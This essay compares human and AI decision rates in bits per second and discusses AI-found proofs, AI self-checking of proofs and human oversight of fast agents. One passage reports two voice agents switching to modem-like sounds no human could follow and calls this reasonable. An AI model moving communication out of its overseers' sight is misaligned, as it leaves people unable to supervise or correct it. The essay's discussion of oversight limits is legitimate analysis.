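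Speed is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 tokens per second and solves none of its problems, while a strong one writes 50 and solves them all. At four bits per token, the method used for typists gives the weak model 4,000 bits per second and the strong one 200. A typist's mistakes lower the count because the typing can be checked against the manuscript. An unsolved problem has no answer to check against, so the method counts a model's fluent mistakes in full.

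### How many tokens settle anything

Zheng and Meister count only actions that change the outcome of a task, whereas most of what a model writes may be reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 1,276 decisions in which a model moved up, down, left or right. The median decision took 1,480 tokens of reasoning, or 5,920 bits by the typist's method. But a choice among four moves carries at most two bits. At 100 tokens per second, the reasoning would take about 15 seconds, so the model would act at no more than about 0.14 bits per second. People also think before they move, and the ten bits don't include their thoughts, so a fair comparison has to leave the model's reasoning out of its bit count too.

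Even within the reasoning, most tokens are highly predictable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, gave contest mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, a small model, and recorded the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction for each of a million tokens. For just over half of them the entropy was below 0.015 bits, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had more than 0.97 bits. These were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which open a new step in an argument, while the most predictable tokens finished words or formulas. If the uncertain fifth averaged two bits each, the average over all tokens would be at most 0.7 bits, and 100 tokens per second would carry at most 70 bits instead of 400. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million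 tokens from three other models, where the most predictable 60% added almost nothing to the total entropy.

Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens "forking tokens". They tested whether these tokens matter by changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Lowering it only at the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.

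*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing small models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The trained model ranked a different token first at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and that token was usually the one the original model ranked second. When the researchers made only those replacements as the original model wrote, it solved as many problems as the trained one. Random replacements gave no improvement.

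These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much steering the model needed. Suppose 20 tokens in 1,000 have to change, and each replacement is one of four alternatives. Identifying the 20 positions takes about 140 bits, and choosing the replacements takes another 40. At ten bits per second, a person could convey all 180 bits in 18 seconds, but finding the corrections would take longer. Akgül and colleagues got them from the trained model, whereas a person would have to read about 800 words, which takes more than three minutes, and recognise each token that needs to change.

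High entropy does not always mark a decision, though. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be unsure whether to write "company" or "company's" when the choice doesn't affect the result. It proposes replacing a token, letting the model continue, and checking whether the result changes. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens contribute to planning, and that most of the others only vary the phrasing. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about what a token's entropy means, and discarding high-entropy tokens sometimes makes answers more accurate.

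Nobody can therefore say exactly how many decisions a model makes per second. If Akgül's estimate that 1% to 4% of tokens are important forks is roughly right, a model writing 100 tokens per second passes between one and four of them per second, about the pace of a skilled person solving a Rubik's cube. The estimate comes from small models doing mathematics and may not hold for the largest ones, but it suggests that a single stream of machine reasoning is much closer to human speed than the comparison with 40 typists implies. However, a company can run thousands of streams at once.

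### Kilobits per second and a trillion bits

Zheng and Meister predict that people will have to stay off roads rebuilt for machines. They argue that people manage with ten bits per second because their ancestors settled in a niche that changes slowly enough, and that engineers have designed today's roads for people with the same limit. They expect machines to process kilobits per second and to excel at every task people now do, because computing power doubles every two years.

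More computing power doesn't guarantee better driving. On today's roads, a machine gains little from handling kilobits per second. By the data-rate theorem, 100 bits per second would be enough to keep up with an error that doubles every hundredth of a second, and few things on a road go wrong that fast. A machine driver probably gains more from reacting sooner and never getting tired. The forecast also leaves out the decision to speed up traffic, which is what makes kilobits per second necessary and shuts people out.

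Something similar has already happened in a small way between machines. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English. After each confirmed that the other was an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow. Xie and Alanwar consider this reasonable, since neither agent needed a code designed for human listeners. A person supervising the conversation would have had to trust a translation.

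Hinton compares people and AI on learning. According to the website Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures, a sentence holds about 100 bits, which is consistent with 20 words of five letters each at one bit per letter. In the CEOInterviews clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they pool what they have learned. That equals ten billion sentences, which a person would need about 3,200 years to take in at ten bits per second.

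The 100 bits include only what a reader of English could not have guessed, while the trillion includes every connection, whether or not the change to it matters. Akgül and colleagues matched the results of a whole course of training by adding adjustable numbers that amounted to less than half a percent of the model's size. If the same held for a model with a trillion connections, the useful part would be a few billion numbers. That is still tens of millions of times the 100 bits in a sentence, so the correction reduces the advantage Hinton describes but does not come close to removing it.

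Sharing what they learn affects the judgment of a model's copies more than how fast they choose. Hinton calls human education slow and painful, and an experienced doctor needs years to pass on a sense of which symptoms to worry about. If one copy of a model learned the same thing, the other copies could have it after the next update.

### What each view implies for the gap

If the rate of choosing limits people, they fall behind AI first in fast tasks such as StarCraft. There the gap grows whenever machines get faster, because people's rate barely changes. The gap need not grow in slow tasks. For example, if a helmsman can already keep a tanker on course, neither the helmsman nor an autopilot would gain anything from choosing at 400 bits per second.

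If each choice can have large effects, better tools make people more productive even though they choose no faster. An AI agent that uses the same tools also benefits. Suppose a person makes ten choices an hour and an agent makes 400, each worth one unit. A tool that triples the value of every choice raises the person's hourly total from 10 to 30 units and the agent's from 400 to 1,200. The agent still produces 40 times as much, but the difference grows from 390 to 1,170 units. This hurts someone who competes with the agent but may benefit someone who employs it. Both conclusions assume that the tool's defaults follow its user's wishes. If the defaults serve the manufacturer instead, a more powerful tool may only produce more of what the manufacturer wanted.

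If judgment is scarcer, the outcome depends on whose judgment is better. Suppose again that a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. A person who makes 1,000 choices and gets 90% of them right earns 800. A machine that makes 40,000 choices earns the same 800 if it is right only 51% of the time. At 49% it loses 800, and at 60% it earns 8,000, ten times as much as the person. So a small improvement in the machine's judgment can turn its speed from a liability into a large advantage.

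AI can therefore overtake people in one field while people stay ahead in another. It has overtaken them in chess, and the best AI forecasters have caught up with the professionals on Metaculus. Mathematics changed in less than five years. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Models now find the proofs themselves. He has given up predicting what they will prove next, though he still thinks they will need help with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Yet in November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so people still had better judgment in some kinds of open-ended research.

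If people are limited by how much they can check, they can keep the right to approve or reject work but lose the ability to use that right well. At 240 tokens per second, the subagents in the Riemann project wrote about 11,500 words per minute, 48 times as fast as a person can read. Someone watching would have had to rely for nearly all of the text on the subagents, which refereed one another's work.

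### The 3-SAT algorithm

The best recent case for testing these views comes from theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, each naming three variables or their opposites. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c greater than zero.

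Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16, 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

By the typist's method, 14 million tokens are 56 million bits, which would take a person 194 eight-hour days to type at ten bits per second. Many complexity theorists have worked far longer than that since 1999, so a shortage of bits cannot explain why none of them found the algorithm; they lacked the right ideas. This supports the view that judgment, or mathematical skill more broadly, is scarcer than speed. Speed probably still helped, because a long search is easier to justify when it takes some computing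 time than when it takes a researcher most of a year.

The bit count doesn't show how useful the algorithm is either. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method practical 3-SAT programs already use.

AI also did much of the checking. Anthropic had the proof formalised in Lean, a proof language. According to the company's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed version.

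People soon began working through the result themselves. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and that Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to work with Ryan Williams to verify and study the refutation of their own hypothesis. Simpler proofs ease the limit on checking, because people have less to work through, but they do not remove it.

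Mathematicians may not manage to simplify every result. Earlier in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in a single night. If each had 10,000 words, reading them all at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than 500 hours, and mathematics takes much longer to read. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) thinks most of the manuscripts are hard to read even for experts. He also warns that a valid Lean proof can prove a different theorem from the one intended if someone mistranslated the statement into Lean. He expects that people will read, understand and, where necessary, repair the proofs, but that this will take considerable time.

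### What gets done and who decides

The phrase "no human input" describes only how Claude found the algorithm, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had raised the question 27 years earlier. People also had a part in choosing the problems for OpenAI's release. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems "given to it", which implies a list of more than 3,700. AI did nearly all the work of finding these proofs, but people had asked the questions.

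How much people direct such projects varies a great deal. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who started the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, is not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and he told it to try again. A choice between trying again and giving up conveys at most one bit, and this one led to a day and a half of work by 60 subagents. But a simple program that always answered "try again" would have had the same effect at that point, so the example shows that a choice can have an enormous effect while involving very little judgment.

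Anthropic's researchers contributed more to a cryptography project that Willison (2026) describes. In July they used the model Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model tended to assume the task was impossible. The researchers told it not to change its targets and to find something worth publishing. A message of 100 letters takes ten seconds to convey at ten bits per second, yet messages of about that length kept the project aimed at a result the researchers wanted.

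A better test of control than the share of bits a person supplies is whether the result would have been different if they had wanted something else. The owner of Ashby's water bath supplies only a few bits an hour but still decides how warm the water is. Anthropic's researchers met this test in the cryptography project, since they could have asked for other targets. Someone who approves every request from a coding agent does not meet it, however much software the agent produces in their name.

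A person can fall further and further behind AI in the amount of work done and still decide what the work is for. Conversely, a manager's department may produce ten times as much after it adopts agents, while the manager decides less than before.

### Keeping control by delegating or by merging

Those who expect people to stay in charge by delegating usually compare them to chief executives. An early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes a near future in which everyone has the equivalent of a ten-person company working for them, then 100 people, then 1,000. What a person achieves would then depend less on technical skill than on the number and quality of their goals. This is similar to Ashby's perfect regulator, whose owner only has to set the target.

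Real agents are not perfect regulators, and a person directing 1,000 of them can give each only 288 bits a day, or about 58 words. Executives with similar numbers of employees direct a few managers, who direct everyone else. This works because employees know much of what the company wants, and because customers, auditors and courts notice many of the failures that the executive misses. Delegating to AI requires substitutes for both the employees' knowledge and these outside checks.

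Competition is a harder problem for this camp. Suppose two companies use the same agents, and one makes its agents wait ten minutes for a person's decision at every important step. Where minutes matter, that company loses business and may eventually stop waiting. People would then give up decisions one at a time, without anyone choosing that result. A rule that makes every competitor wait would prevent this, much as StarCraft's organisers made the programs play at a human pace. Delegation is therefore easier to defend in fields that are already slow or that people can slow down.

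The same essay concludes that people will probably have to augment their brains to keep up with what AI produces. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that people could either become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Musk wants Neuralink's implants for much the same reason. Their concern about understanding is serious, because someone who no longer follows what their agents are doing can't set sensible goals for them, even with full legal authority. People also know many things they can't put into words, and a device that read brain activity might pass some of this knowledge to an AI.

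However, a merger could not preserve control by matching the speed of machines. Today's implants convey text more slowly than speech does. Even if a future implant reached 100 bits per second, ten times the supposed ceiling, its user would produce only a quarter as much information as one model writing 100 tokens per second, and about a tenth as much as the Riemann project. The AI would have to supply most of the detail, and the person would still have to confirm which of its guesses were right, which Jiang expects to remain slow.

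Such a merger would amount to delegation with better defaults, which could still help a lot. In the earlier example of a program with 20,000 decisions that matter to the user, defaults that were right 96% of the time left the user about 4,850 bits to specify. If access to brain activity raised this accuracy to 99%, only about 1,600 bits would be left. The user could then specify the program in about a third of the time while choosing at the same speed.

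People may not need surgery for this. The devices Hyperdimensional's essay describes are mostly wearable, and it says a breakthrough in interface design might be enough. Loosmore sees more room for improvement in what agents show people than in what people tell agents, since a good diagram can convey far more per second than a written summary. He concedes that nobody knows the upper limit well, and that a better display doesn't help when the person's instructions are the slow part.

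The essay's greatest concern is whether people could refuse to merge. It expresses hope that they will be able to opt out for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but doubt that market forces alone would allow it. Someone who turned down an implant might then be in the same position as the company that waits ten minutes for a person's decision.
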